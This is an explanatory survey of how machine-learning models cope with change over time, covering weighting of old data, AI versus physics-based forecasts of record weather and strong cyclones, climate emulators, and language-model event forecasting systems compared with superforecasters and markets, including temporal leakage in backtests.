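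A forecaster who knew that the mean was rising in a straight line could cut the error to about 0.004 by fitting a line to all 1,000 points. If the drift had reversed 100 steps ago, however, the fitted line would overshoot the current mean by about 1.6, for a squared error of about 2.6, while the 27-point average would still have an error of about 0.055. The short average is therefore safer when the trend might turn.

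In the Reality Check experiments by Madaan and colleagues, each model started from the one before it. Unlike a model trained only on the newest data, the latest model was therefore still influenced by older data, though that influence faded with each round of training. This may be one reason the latest model was so hard to beat.

Jeong, Johari and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal Empirical Risk Minimization under Temporal Distribution Shifts*, derive the best fading pattern for a more general kind of drift. They assume that the distribution changes through many small, random shifts, which remain after a developer has dealt with trends, seasons and other predictable changes. Their method, RIDER, gives the data from k periods ago a weight β_k and chooses the weights to suit the next period. When every period supplies the same number of cases, the expected excess error is proportional to

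E[(W_{T+1} − Σ β_k W_{T+1−k})²] + r · Σ β_k².

W_t is the random factor by which period t makes a given kind of case more or less common, and r measures how noisy the samples are compared with the shifts. The first term is the error from drift and the second is the error from noise, as in the window calculation. If noise dominates, the formula gives all the data equal weight. If drift dominates, it gives recent data more weight, and the weights may fall off exponentially, depending on how the shifts are related over time.

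The researchers applied RIDER to the final layer of Wild-Time's yearbook models, again training on portraits from before 1970 and testing on later ones. Accuracy rose by 0.2 to 5.6 points for 10 of the 11 training methods they tried. With standard training, it rose from 80.9% to 84.0%. These gains are useful, but most of the drop from 98% remains.

In a second test, RIDER predicted the next day's volatility for 15 stock indices between 2006 and 2012. It did better than pooling the data or using only the last ten weeks, and about as well as ordinary exponential weighting, which is already common in finance. Jeong and colleagues suggest this may explain why exponential weighting works. Their method still assumes that the distribution keeps shifting in the same way, so that past shifts show how quickly old data lose their value.

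### Forecasting which old model will suit the future

In *Scaling Up Temporal Domain Generalization via Temporal Experts Averaging*, Liu, Miller and colleagues (2025) report that a more ambitious method improved results on all seven benchmarks they tested. They train one model on all past data, then adapt copies of it to individual periods. They reduce the differences between these copies to a few main directions and use a standard time-series method to forecast where the next period's model would lie. The final model averages the copies, giving more weight to those nearest the forecast.

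The forecast therefore affects only the mix. Each weight in the final model must stay within the range of the past ones, which avoids the wild results that extrapolation can produce. Average accuracy on later periods was 75.8%, compared with 72.7% for standard training and 74.1% for the copy adapted to the latest period. This doesn't directly contradict the Reality Check result, because this method could revisit all the past data, whereas Madaan and colleagues averaged models that had each been trained without returning to earlier data.

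It is less clear how much of the gain came from forecasting. Liu and colleagues also ran their method with the past periods in random order, which destroys any trend. On the portraits, the shuffled version kept 7.0 points of a 7.5-point advantage over standard training, so most of the benefit there must have come from averaging several related models, which often helps even when time plays no part. On satellite images, it kept only 1.1 of 2.7 points, which is better evidence that the order of the periods contained useful information. The researchers say their method relies on smooth change and that they can't guarantee good performance after an abrupt one.

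### Looking up recent answers

Another way to cope with change is to keep the model fixed but give it newer examples to use. Gammell, Thapaliya and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Query History*, built a classifier with access to a store of past cases and their correct labels. For each new case, one part of the system selects a few stored examples and another part, trained together with the first, uses them to make the prediction. New labelled cases keep entering the store after training ends, so the predictions can change without changing the weights.

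Gammell and colleagues tested this on Amazon reviews of electronics. The system trained on reviews from before 2014 and had to classify later ones as positive or negative, with access to the previous 1.9 million reviews. An ordinary classifier worked almost as well on the later reviews as on the early ones. The researchers suggest that this may be because the language model that converted the reviews into numbers had trained on text from after 2023. They therefore created a larger shift by changing the definition of a positive review, from more than three stars before 2014 to more than one star afterwards.

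This is an artificial case of concept drift. The system lost less accuracy than an ordinary classifier when it retrieved only recent labels. It did no better than the ordinary classifier when it also retrieved the text of the old reviews, perhaps because the extra material obscured the useful signal.

Nobody could have learned the new definition from reviews written before 2014. The system detected the change from correct labels that arrived afterwards. It is therefore useful where labels arrive quickly, as they might for some kinds of fraud, but not before the first ones arrive. The Reality Check study would have excluded the system because it uses data from after the training cut-off.

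### Accurate models that decay quickly

The choice of model also affects how fast accuracy falls. In *Drift Happens*, Holzinger and Colletti (2026) compared many kinds of neural network on portraits, Amazon reviews and research papers. They trained each network on all data up to each of several cut-off dates and measured the difference between its score at the cut-off and its average score on later periods.

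On the portraits, the most accurate networks lost the most accuracy. Two convolutional networks, which look for small visual patterns anywhere in an image, fell from about 93% to 79%, while a small, simple network that treats the image as an unstructured list of pixels fell from 69% to 62%. Maps of the pixels that most affected the predictions suggest a reason: a convolutional network relied mainly on details around the eyes, while the simple network used the whole picture. Holzinger and Colletti argue that the fine details that best separate the groups in one period are also the first to change.

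They conclude that the model with the best score at training time is often the least robust later. That model can still be the more accurate one on later data. The convolutional networks decayed twice as fast but were still 17 points more accurate, on average, on later portraits. With Amazon reviews, the networks that read words in order declined more than a simpler one that ignores order, but their average error on later reviews was slightly lower. The simpler network overtook them only on the most distant years. Someone who plans to retrain every year would do better to compare models on data from one year after the cut-off than to pick the one with the slowest decay.

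Networks that other developers had already trained on large collections of images or text generally decayed more slowly when the researchers left their weights unchanged and fitted only a small final part. How much a network decayed also depended on the dataset. The language model DeBERTa-v3 was the steadiest on Amazon reviews but one of the two that decayed most on research papers. Most of the other networks lost only about 3 points on the papers. Their inputs came from RoBERTa, a 2019 language model that had already learned much of the vocabulary in papers that counted as future data in the test.

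## Weather models and extremes beyond the historical record

The atmosphere obeys the same physics in every decade and only the mix of inputs changes, so changes in weather are a case of covariate shift. Forecasting is hard when the inputs fall outside the range of the training data, as with a cyclone stronger than any on record. The model must then extrapolate from milder weather, which is a different task from extending the trend in a model's weights.

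### Two ways to make a forecast

A physics-based weather model solves equations that describe how the atmosphere changes. The best-known example is HRES, the high-resolution model of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF). Its equations apply to record heatwaves as well as to ordinary weather.

An AI weather model learns from ERA5, ECMWF's reconstruction of past weather, which combines old observations with a physical model to cover the whole globe. Developers usually train on the years from 1979 to about 2017. In a typical design, a neural network learns to predict the state of the atmosphere six hours ahead:

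x(t + 6 hours) = M(x(t), θ).

Here x(t) lists temperature, wind, pressure and other quantities at every point of a global grid, and θ stands for the network's weights. The forecaster feeds each prediction back in as the next input, so 20 six-hour steps give a five-day forecast. These networks, most of which contain no physical equations, run at least 10,000 times faster than physics-based models, and several are more accurate on average for up to ten days ahead.

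### Deleting the strongest storms

A network of this kind might learn enough physics from weak storms to forecast violent ones. To test this, Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, retrained an early AI weather model called FourCastNet on altered histories. The lower the air pressure at a cyclone's centre, the stronger the storm, so they used pressure to decide what to delete. They made five training sets from the ERA5 data for 1979–2015:

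- the full data;
- the data without any moment when pressure somewhere in the tropics was below 988 hectopascals, which removed roughly all cyclones of Categories 3 to 5 and a quarter of the data;
- the data without a random quarter, but with all those strong cyclones still included;
- the data without strong cyclones in the western Pacific only;
- the data without strong cyclones in the North Atlantic only.

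They trained five networks on each set, 25 in all, and tested them on 20 storms from 2018–2023 whose pressure in ERA5 fell below 970 hectopascals, roughly Category 5, the highest category. Each network forecast each storm from 51 slightly different starting states.

Hurricane Lee is typical of the 20 storms. In September 2023 its winds strengthened by 140 km/h in a day. Networks trained on the full data forecast this fairly well, though about a day late, and almost all of their 255 forecasts reached pressures below 970 hectopascals. The networks trained without strong cyclones all forecast that Lee would weaken at first, and their forecast pressures stayed above 980 hectopascals for the full five days. When a forecast began with a cyclone stronger than any in the training data, these networks predicted that it would weaken towards the range they were trained on. Anyone relying on them would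 have expected a moderate Category 3 storm and had no sign that the forecast was wrong.

The networks that lost a random quarter of the data did about as well as those trained on all of it, so a shortage of data does not explain the failure. Every training set also included storms outside the tropics, which often reach such low pressures, but those storms get their energy differently and their winds depend less closely on their pressure. Sun and colleagues also checked a physical balance between wind and pressure that holds in real cyclones. The networks trained on the full data violated it about as badly as the others, so these violations can't be the main reason for the difference in performance.

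Networks whose training data lacked strong cyclones from only one ocean did much better. They forecast that every test storm in that ocean would intensify, and many of their pressure forecasts fell well below 970 hectopascals. For 3 of the 13 western Pacific storms, they matched the networks trained on the full data. This transfer surprised the researchers, because the inputs implicitly reveal location and a network could have learned separate rules for each ocean. Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues report in *SIAM News* that other AI weather models show similar transfer between regions for extreme rainfall.

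The usual average scores did not reveal any of this. All the versions were about equally accurate on global weather, tropical weather and weaker cyclones, and even on the paths of the strongest cyclones. Rare events have little effect on global averages. Suppose violent storms affect one forecast value in 1,000, and deleting them from the training data makes the squared error on those values 25 times larger. If the error was the same everywhere beforehand, the average squared error rises by only 2.4%.

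### Records that fell in 2020

New weather records make it possible to test models on unprecedented extremes without retraining them. In *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026) identified the highest and lowest temperatures and the highest wind speed in ERA5 for each land location and calendar month in 1979–2017, then looked for later values beyond those limits. They found 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records in 2020, although a single heatwave can account for many of the heat records.

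The study compared HRES with three AI models, GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi. Across all the weather of 2020, the AI models were generally more accurate than HRES, except for Pangu-Weather on temperature. For record-breaking heat, cold and wind, HRES was more accurate at almost every lead time (the time between making a forecast and the moment it predicts). Its advantage was largest at short lead times, and the results for 2018 were similar.

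The AI models also forecast too few records, and their errors grew almost in proportion to the margin by which a record was broken. Zhang and colleagues describe this as a soft cap on the forecasts near the most extreme local value in the training data, and conclude that the models have a structural problem with extrapolation. In Carbon Brief's *Traditional models still 'outperform AI' for extreme weather forecasts*, Fischer calls the result a "warning shot" against replacing traditional models too quickly.

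### A fair chance of a record, and an average below it

The three AI models give one number for each place and time. Networks trained to minimise squared error learn to forecast the average of the possible outcomes, and that average can stay below the existing record even when a new record is quite likely.

Suppose a town's record high is 40°C and, given everything known three days ahead, the possible temperatures follow a bell curve with an average of 38°C and a standard deviation of 2°C. The chance of a new record is about 16%. The single forecast with the lowest expected squared error is 38°C, which is below the record.

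If the same situation arises 100 times, about 16 days will break the record, with an average temperature of about 41°C. The forecast of 38°C will be about 3 degrees too low on those days, on average. On the roughly two days above 42°C, it will be too low by an average of 4.7 degrees. The error grows with the margin by which the record is broken, as in the 2020 data, even though this forecaster knows the exact probabilities and has no trouble extrapolating. Errors that grow this way are therefore weak evidence of a cap.

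Looking only at days when a record fell creates another problem, known as the forecaster's dilemma. Someone who predicted 41°C every time would do very well on the 16 record days, and the false alarms on the other 84 wouldn't count. Zhang and colleagues acknowledged this problem and also used measures that count false alarms, on which HRES still performed better.

A physics-based forecast is one possible course of the weather rather than an average, so it can reach a record more easily, but that alone would not make it more accurate on record days. If it were a random draw from the same bell curve, its typical (root-mean-square) error on those days would be 3.8 degrees, compared with 3.2 for the constant forecast of 38°C. Something else must explain HRES's lead, such as a tendency to forecast too many extremes, better information about them, or the data used to judge the forecasts.

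Biegert, Zhang and two other statisticians (2026) later examined some of these possibilities in *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* They compared HRES with three AI models on the records of 2022, judging all four against the same data. The table combines lead times from one to ten days.

| Model | Heat records missed | Heat forecasts that were false alarms | Wind records missed | Wind forecasts that were false alarms |
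|---|---|---|---|---|
| HRES (physics-based) | 47% | 65% | 62% | 62% |
| GraphCast | 70% | 50% | 91% | 68% |
| Pangu-Weather | 82% | 50% | 96% | 76% |
| Aurora | 73% | 29% | 90% | 36% |

HRES forecast heat records about 1.5 times as often as they occurred, while the AI models forecast them 0.4 to 0.6 times as often. HRES forecast almost exactly the right number of wind records, while the AI models forecast less than a third as many as occurred.

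The ranking depended on how the researchers scored these errors. HRES generally did best when they counted only record-breaking days. At longer lead times, it did worst on a score that penalises false alarms three times as heavily as misses of the same size. On a third score, which first converts each model's forecasts into probabilities, HRES had no consistent lead. Biegert and colleagues conclude that all the models contain roughly the same information about extremes, though Pangu-Weather has somewhat less. An earlier paper, *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (2026), used the third score and found GraphCast and FuXi more informative than HRES in most settings. That score fits the conversion to the same outcomes it uses for testing, so it measures what a model could achieve after ideal correction rather than what a forecaster would have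 had at the time.

### AI models that forecast probabilities

Probabilistic AI models avoid the problem with averages by producing dozens of possible forecasts, called an ensemble. If 8 of 50 forecasts exceed the record, the estimated chance of a record is 16%. ECMWF also runs a physics-based ensemble, so both approaches can produce this kind of forecast.

In October 2026, two groups compared them on the records of 2022. One of their measures was the Brier score, the squared error used in the clinic example. Lower scores are better. For the town with the 40°C record, a forecaster who always gives a record a 16% chance scores 0.134, while one who always rules it out scores 0.16. "Skill" here means the percentage by which a model improves on the score of ECMWF's ensemble.

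In *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models*, Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026) tested WeatherNext 2 and an operational version of GenCast on heat over land, from 12 hours to five days ahead. For record heat three days ahead, WeatherNext 2 had a skill of 24% and GenCast 21%. For extreme heat in general, their skill fell from about 30% at 12 hours to between 14% and 18% at five days. In the physics-based ensemble, 39–45% of records were hotter than every forecast, compared with 9–17% for WeatherNext 2 and 11–21% for GenCast.

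Both AI models beat the physics-based ensemble in every region. WeatherNext 2 had a skill of more than 30% in Asia, but only 9–12% on records in Australia and the southern mid-latitudes, where GenCast's lead shrank to 1–2%. A standard statistical correction, fitted to the ensemble's errors in 2018 and 2019, reduced the ensemble's complete misses to 9–16%, but improved its Brier score on records by only 14%, so the AI models stayed ahead.

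In *Beyond the record*, Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues (2026) studied forecasts of cold and wind as well as heat, up to ten days ahead. They tested WeatherNext 2, a small version of GenCast, ArchesWeatherGen and U-Cast, on a coarser grid. Their main score reflects both the chance of a record and the margin by which it might be broken. Two days ahead, all four AI models beat the physics-based ensemble, by 18–34% for heat and 34–41% for cold. At ten days, the gains were 2–10% for heat and 9–17% for cold. For wind at two days, three models beat the ensemble by 16–19%, but the small GenCast did 29% worse.

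The researchers then moved the threshold beyond the old record, in steps based on how much each location's monthly extremes usually vary from year to year. At two steps beyond the record, the AI models' advantage on heat two days ahead grew to 55–62%. This is limited evidence of extrapolation, because only 28 cases of such heat occurred and most of the gain came from avoiding false alarms. The physics-based ensemble had forecast such heat eight times too often. On the 28 actual cases, WeatherNext 2 did 18% worse than the ensemble on a score covering the full range of forecast temperatures. The evidence for cold is better. On the 203 cases that far below the old records, WeatherNext 2's average error in the part of the forecast beyond that level was about half the ensemble's.

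### Which weather counts as true

These results also depend on which reconstruction of the weather is treated as the truth. Wessel and colleagues mainly used the analysis from which HRES starts its forecasts. That analysis contained 795,818 heat records for 2022, while ERA5 contained 622,799, and only 317,268 appeared in both. When judged against ERA5, the two AI models lost much of their advantage, and the physics-based ensemble had better Brier scores on records at some lead times.

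Measurements from 5,778 weather stations offer a further check on both AI models, because neither had trained on them directly. On the station records, WeatherNext 2's skill was 10% at three days and 19% at three and a half days, and GenCast's was 7% and 16%. Both models therefore remained ahead, though at three days their lead was smaller than on the main data.

Zhang and colleagues had judged the AI models mainly against ERA5 but had judged HRES against its own analysis. Van Velthoven and colleagues repeated the 2020 comparison, judging all the models against the same data. Two days ahead, the AI models were more accurate than HRES on heat and cold records when the researchers used ERA5 both to choose the records and to measure the errors. HRES was more accurate when they measured the errors against its own analysis. On wind records, HRES had smaller errors either way. Its advantage on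 the strength of record winds is therefore more robust than its advantage on temperature, which depends heavily on the reference data.

### When the climate itself moves

Weather can break a record while its distribution stays almost the same, but over several decades climate change shifts the whole distribution. This shift matters for climate emulators because they may have to run for decades or centuries of simulated time. Climate emulators are machine-learning models that imitate all or part of a slow physical simulation.

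Stanley-Clamp, Christensen and colleagues (2026), in *No Epoch Like the Present*, first looked for the shift in ERA5. They compared 1979–1988 with four later periods, using temperature, rainfall, moisture and a measure of pressure high in the atmosphere. The evidence of a shift grew stronger with each later period.

Data from a warmer future don't exist yet, so the researchers used the change from the cooler season to the warmer one as a substitute. To check whether this works, they trained up to 200 small networks per region to predict rainfall, and measured how well they performed across both the change of season and the change in climate from 1979–1988 to 2019–2025. In three of four regions, the networks that performed better across seasons also tended to perform better across the two periods.

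For the main test they used emulators of small-scale processes such as clouds and convection. They trained seven designs on one season at a time in each of four regions, three times each, which made 336 models. They then tested every model on the other three seasons. Some seasons are harder to predict than others, so they compared each model with one trained on the season in question:

relative error = error of a model trained on season i and tested on season j / error of a model trained and tested on season j.

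A ratio of 1.5 means that training on a different season raised the error by half. This experiment measured an actual increase in error, whereas the total variation bound only limits how large the increase can be. In every region and for every design, the ratio tended to grow with the distance between the two seasons' distributions, although training on a different season reduced the error in some cases.

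The researchers tried a simple physical model with only 38 adjustable numbers to estimate sunlight and heat radiation at the surface. It was the most robust model but the least accurate on the season used to fit it. A set of small networks, with separate ones for clear and cloudy skies and only the relevant inputs for each, fell between the physical model and the standard networks in both robustness and accuracy on that season. The test is harsher than normal use because a real emulator trains on every season, so a warm day that is new for January may resemble many in its April data.

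Subel and Zanna (2026), in *Paleoclimate Boundary Conditions as an Out-of-Sample Test for the Forced Response*, trained an ocean emulator on about 290 years of a simulation of the pre-industrial climate. They then tested it with the winds, heat flow and sunlight at the ocean surface from a simulation of the world 6,000 years ago, when the Earth's orbit was slightly different. The temperature and salinity values formed new patterns, but almost all of them were familiar. At most 0.01% in any region lay outside the pre-industrial range, compared with up to 0.7% in a simulation of strong warming.

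The emulator reproduced many of the patterns but made them too weak. For changes in the seasonal temperature range in the upper 500 metres of the Pacific, its map had a correlation of 0.87 with the simulation, where 1 is a perfect match in pattern, but the changes were only 66% as strong. Two simpler models, which used surface conditions but not the current state of the ocean, had correlations of 0.13 and 0.27. For the long-term temperature change between 200 and 1,000 metres down, the emulator's map had a correlation of 0.01, and it missed a slow cooling that builds up over many years.

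Test error on the training climate again did not reliably show which saved versions of the emulator would respond well. As training went on, the correlation between the emulator's long-term response and the true one in the Pacific fell from between 0.44 and 0.67 to an average of 0.21, and a second training run also got worse. Subel and Zanna reported results from an early version because they could see the later decline on the ancient climate, a check that someone projecting the climate of 2100 cannot make.

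### New to one place, or new everywhere

The results of the cyclone experiment and the October studies seem to conflict on extrapolation because the studies tested different things. Sun and colleagues removed every strong tropical cyclone worldwide from the training data. The October studies defined extremes by local records, and a temperature that breaks the record in London may be ordinary in Madrid. A global model can learn from hot days elsewhere, much as FourCastNet learned about strong Atlantic cyclones from Pacific ones.

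AI models can therefore forecast heat and cold beyond local records. For wind, the results differ between models, and some models lose their advantage well beyond the record or at long lead times. The October studies cover only one year and compare the AI models with a single physics-based ensemble.

The finding that FourCastNet couldn't learn about the strongest cyclones from weaker ones still holds. The objection about averages doesn't apply, because all 25 networks had the same design and training method, and those trained on strong cyclones could forecast them. But the finding covers only one older model and one kind of storm. Sun and colleagues expect it to apply to newer models that learn in a similar way, but neither October study retrained a probabilistic model without strong storms. Wessel and colleagues say their results do not rule out limits on extrapolation.

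Sun and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues both suggest using physics-based models to simulate storms stronger than any in the historical data, then adding the simulated storms to the training data. An AI model could then learn about such storms before they happen, provided the simulations are realistic. Until someone shows that this works, Zhang and colleagues recommend running AI and physics-based models side by side.

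## Language models forecasting events after their training ends

Forecasting systems built on large language models start from the latest news, much as an AI weather model starts from the latest state of the atmosphere. A language model's training data stop at a cutoff date, so the model contains no record of later events, but the system around it can look them up. By the second half of 2026, the best of these systems forecast political, economic and other events about as well as skilled human forecasters, at least for events a few weeks or months away.

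### How a system makes a forecast

The model's weights stay fixed after training. Developers build a program, called a scaffold, around the model. In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (2026), Alexander describes how a scaffold leads the model through a long research process with prompts, tools and advice on when to start helper agents.

Metaculus, a website that hosts forecasting questions, runs some simple systems of this kind as a baseline. According to Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results* (2026), they generally work like this:

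1. The program searches the internet for news about the question.
2. The model receives the question, the rules for settling it, a summary of the news and today's date.
3. It writes down how much time is left, what the answer would be if nothing changed, and one scenario for each possible answer.
4. It gives a probability. The prompt tells it to put extra weight on the status quo, "since the world changes slowly most of the time".
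5. The program runs the prompt five times and submits a combined forecast.

More elaborate systems do more research and combine different models. The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs the ForecastBench leaderboard, asked two leading teams for their methods. The institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* reports that xAI gave its Grok model search tools and averaged eight forecasts. Cassi AI's system broke each question into smaller ones, searched for current information, discarded anything irrelevant or old, and combined forecasts from several models. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) describes a system in which a supervising agent reconciles conflicting forecasts and a statistical correction then adjusts for the model's usual biases.

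Much of the research goes into base rates, the frequencies of similar events in the past. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), a Telling the Future article whose writer works with the forecasting company Preseen, describes this as the main advantage of AI systems. People often rely on judgement because a full analysis would take too long, while a system can look up a base rate for almost every part of a question. Preseen's system read Amharic election results in PDF files for one question and checked Vatican newsletters for the Pope's travel plans for another.

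### The Brier score

One Metaculus question asked whether the AI company Anthropic would be a designated supply-chain risk on 1 May 2026. Suppose a system gave this an 80% chance. The Brier score is the same squared error as in the clinic and weather examples. With p for the probability and y for the outcome (1 for yes, 0 for no), it is

Brier score = (p − y)².

The answer was yes, so the system would score (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04. If the answer had been no, the system would have scored 0.64. Someone who always says 50% scores 0.25.

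Overstating confidence worsens a forecaster's average score. If events of some kind happen 80% of the time, a forecaster who says 80% averages 0.16, one who says 90% averages 0.17, and one who says 100% averages 0.20. A score somewhat below 0.25 doesn't require much skill. In the spring 2026 contest that included the Anthropic question, 67% of the yes-or-no questions were resolved as no. Someone who knew only this and gave yes a 33% chance every time would have scored about 0.22.

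### Level with skilled forecasters

In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* compared the latest AI systems with superforecasters, people with exceptionally accurate forecasting records. Half of ForecastBench's questions concern standard data series, such as share prices, and the other half come from prediction markets and forecasting websites. Cassi's system ranked first overall and was the first AI system to rank above the superforecasters' median forecast on the market questions.

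The institute tested whether the overall differences could be due to chance. For Cassi, the p-value was 0.41, meaning a lead at least as large would appear 41% of the time if the system and the superforecasters were equally accurate. Systems from xAI and Google DeepMind were also statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters, with p-values of 0.14 to 0.16. Failing to find a difference doesn't prove there is none. The institute described the results as more consistent with parity than with an AI lead.

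The human forecasts in the comparison also date from 2024. The superforecasters and the latest models answered entirely different questions, so the institute has to adjust for how difficult each set was. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* (2026) objects that these superforecasters worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts, whereas they normally discuss questions and revise their answers. Good Judgment has an interest in the comparison because it sells superforecasters' predictions, but the objection is reasonable. The institute planned a new round of human forecasts for autumn 2026.

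Metaculus avoids this problem in its FutureEval contests by giving people and AI systems, or bots, the same questions at nearly the same time. In the spring contest, ten professional forecasters had three days for each question. The bots answered in the last hour and a half and couldn't see the professionals' forecasts. Metaculus formed a team from the ten bots that had done best on other questions and took the median of their probabilities. When the answer to a question is yes, the bot team's score is

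100 × ln(bot team's probability / professionals' probability).

*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) lists the averages for every contest so far between the two teams. A negative average means the professionals did better. The third column below converts each average into the probability the bots would have assigned to the correct answer if the professionals had assigned it 60%.

| Contest | Bot team's average score | Bots' equivalent of a 60% forecast | Significant lead for professionals? |
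|---|---|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 | 53.6% | Yes |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 | 54.9% | No |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 | 50.3% | Yes |
| April–June 2025 | −20.03 | 49.1% | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | 59.3% | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | 59.8% | No |

The professionals' lead of 0.26 points in the summer was not statistically significant (p = 0.935), but four of the ten professionals individually beat every bot. Adding more bots to the team didn't help, since a team of all 274 scored −12.08. A median gives weak forecasters as much influence as strong ones, unlike the exponential weights that keep regret against the best predictor low.

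The Hindustan Times reported that on 5 September 2026 an AI system won the seasonal Metaculus Cup, an open forecasting competition, for the first time, and that other AI systems came second and fifth among hundreds of entrants. The questions covered topics such as the price of crude oil and the spread of a hantavirus outbreak. Jeffrey Liang built the winning system in less than 150 hours for a couple of thousand dollars.

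The Cup is weaker evidence than FutureEval, because its human entrants are not necessarily the best forecasters and its scoring rewards answering many questions. For example, *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that a simple Metaculus bot in the previous Cup ranked 33rd against 1,130 people, but also 33rd against only the 54 who had answered more than three-quarters of the questions.

### Can anyone beat the price?

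In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens, so the price works as a probability. ForecastBench gives entrants the market price, or a website's combined forecast, as it stood ten days before their answers are due. A system can therefore score well by repeating the number it was given.

In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) compared 527 entries with the market. After correction for multiple testing, 442 did significantly worse and none did significantly better. Always submitting the displayed market price would have scored 70.9 on ForecastBench's 0–100 scale, where higher is better. About three-quarters of the systems on the leaderboard scored no higher than that. The superforecasters scored 75.6 and Cassi 76.6.

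The main test is slightly harsher than Dominus describes. It compares each forecast with the price on the day the answers were due, not the older price entrants had received. The newer price was a little more accurate, with a Brier score of 0.077 against 0.084 where both were available. An entrant could therefore improve on the price it received and still fail the test.

Cassi's system (p = 0.004) and the superforecasters (p = 0.017) did beat the newer price if one ignores the other 525 tests. Dominus thinks ignoring them is fair because other people had singled out both beforehand. That is less convincing for Cassi's system, since the institute had singled it out for its high rank on the same leaderboard.

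The institute told Dominus that the newer price is the right standard for systems that have tools, and that it plans to retire a separate leaderboard for models without tools. In this reply, the institute explained its scoring but didn't dispute the count. In July it claimed only that AI systems match superforecasters, so that result doesn't depend on their beating the market.

Good Judgment supports the same criticism with an earlier finding by the institute that GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it received. It also cites a *Financial Times* test on the US central bank's interest-rate decisions, in which an AI system did about as well as the market but, according to its own output, relied heavily on market-based trackers.

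Some systems seem to add information beyond the market price. *AIA Forecaster* reports that its system was less accurate than the market on a set of heavily traded questions, but that combining the two was more accurate than the market alone. That would not happen if the system had only copied the price. According to the Hindustan Times, the company FutureSearch made 6% between June and September by betting where its system disagreed with a market, and a developer at Preseen turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months. The developer's return was among the best in that market's history, so it is weak evidence of what a typical system would earn.

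### When answers leak into the test

The contests above asked about events that had not yet happened. Waiting for the outcomes is slow, so developers also use backtests. Temporal leakage is hard to rule out in a backtest of a language model, because the answer may be in the training data or in a page the system finds by searching.

One way to try to stop a model from answering from memory is to tell it to ignore whatever it learned after the forecast date. In *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave nine models 477 Metaculus questions and told them to use only knowledge from before January 2023. Without that instruction, the models had a large advantage on questions whose answers could have been in their training data. The instruction removed only 48% of that advantage.

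Newer questions might have been harder, so Li and colleagues also compared two models on the same questions from late 2024. DeepSeek-V3.2, whose training data ran to about the end of that year, had a better Brier score (0.136) than GPT-5.1 (0.204), whose data stopped in September. On later questions that neither could have seen, DeepSeek was slightly worse, at 0.23 against 0.21.

Checking a model's written reasoning didn't reveal the problem. With the instruction in place, about 98% of the reasoning didn't mention later events, but the scores still showed an advantage. Models with extra training in reasoning mentioned later events least and had the largest remaining advantage.

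The other leak comes from search engines. Google and DuckDuckGo let users restrict a search to pages from before a chosen date, and many backtests rely on this filter. El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, checked about 73,000 pages that such searches returned for some 390 questions.

| | Google | DuckDuckGo |
|---|---|---|
| Questions with a major leak on at least one page | 71% | 81% |
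| Questions with the answer on at least one page | 41% | 55% |

The filters fail because web pages change. For a question about whether North Korea would launch another intercontinental missile before 2024, one search returned a 2017 database that its owners had kept updating through 2023. Another result was a 2016 article whose list of related stories included one about a launch in December 2023. The dates on pages can also be wrong. One page gave 2020 as its last update but mentioned that Finland had joined NATO in 2023. A page can also reveal an answer by what it leaves out, as when a timeline of conflict between the United States and Iran runs to 2025 and lists no war.

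To measure the effect, El Lahib and colleagues gave a language model different sets of pages for 93 questions. Its Brier score was 0.242 with clean pages and 0.108 with pages containing major leaks. They chose questions for which at least one page gave away the answer, so the average effect across all questions would be smaller.

A model can gain from a leak even if it only partly remembers the answer. Suppose an honest forecast for an event is 40%, and the event happens. The Brier score is 0.36. If a vague memory moves the forecast halfway to the truth, to 70%, the score falls by three-quarters, to 0.09. In *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, Zhang and Stadie (2026) derive the general rule that a leak that moves the forecast a fraction w of the way to the truth removes a share w(2 − w) of the honest Brier score.

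Zhang and Stadie also show that a common test for leakage is unreliable. Auditors often compare a model's scores on questions from before and after its training cutoff, and treat better scores on the older questions as a sign of leakage. But models can also score better on those questions because they have more legitimate background knowledge about periods close to their cutoff. Even on questions settled after the cutoff, whose answers no model could have seen, four of five leading models did significantly better on the earlier ones. Zhang and Stadie prove that scores alone can't separate leakage from this effect or from skill, so auditors also need a comparison, such as a similar model with an earlier cutoff. Using such comparisons, they found no significant leakage at the cutoffs they tested in five models that had looked suspicious.

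The size of the effect also depends on the task. Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Senthilkumar (2026), in *Reading or Remembering?*, gave language models statements by the US central bank and used the output in forecasts of economic growth. Most of the modern models had memorised which years had strong growth. But any benefit this gave the forecasts was only a few percent of the typical error, too small for the study to distinguish from chance. A memorised election result fully answers a question about who won, while a vague memory that 2021 was a good year adds little to a growth forecast that already uses a lot of other data.

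### Present evidence and past relations

A forecasting system copes with change by using new inputs, not by changing its weights. On day t, its forecast has the form

p = f(question, evidence on day t; θ),

where θ stands for the fixed weights. The evidence changes every day, but the way the model gets from evidence to a probability stays the same. The missed-appointments clinic had no records from which to learn that the practice next door would close. A system that searched the local news might have found the announcement, and it could then have used what it had learned about other closures.

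This is different from having learned how future events will be distributed. A language model without search will still give a probability for an event after its cutoff, so its weights imply something about the future, but these forecasts are poor. Dominus found that ForecastBench's own baseline models scored about 51.5 on market questions when they weren't given the market price, barely better than the 50 for always answering 50%. With the price, the same models scored 68.1.

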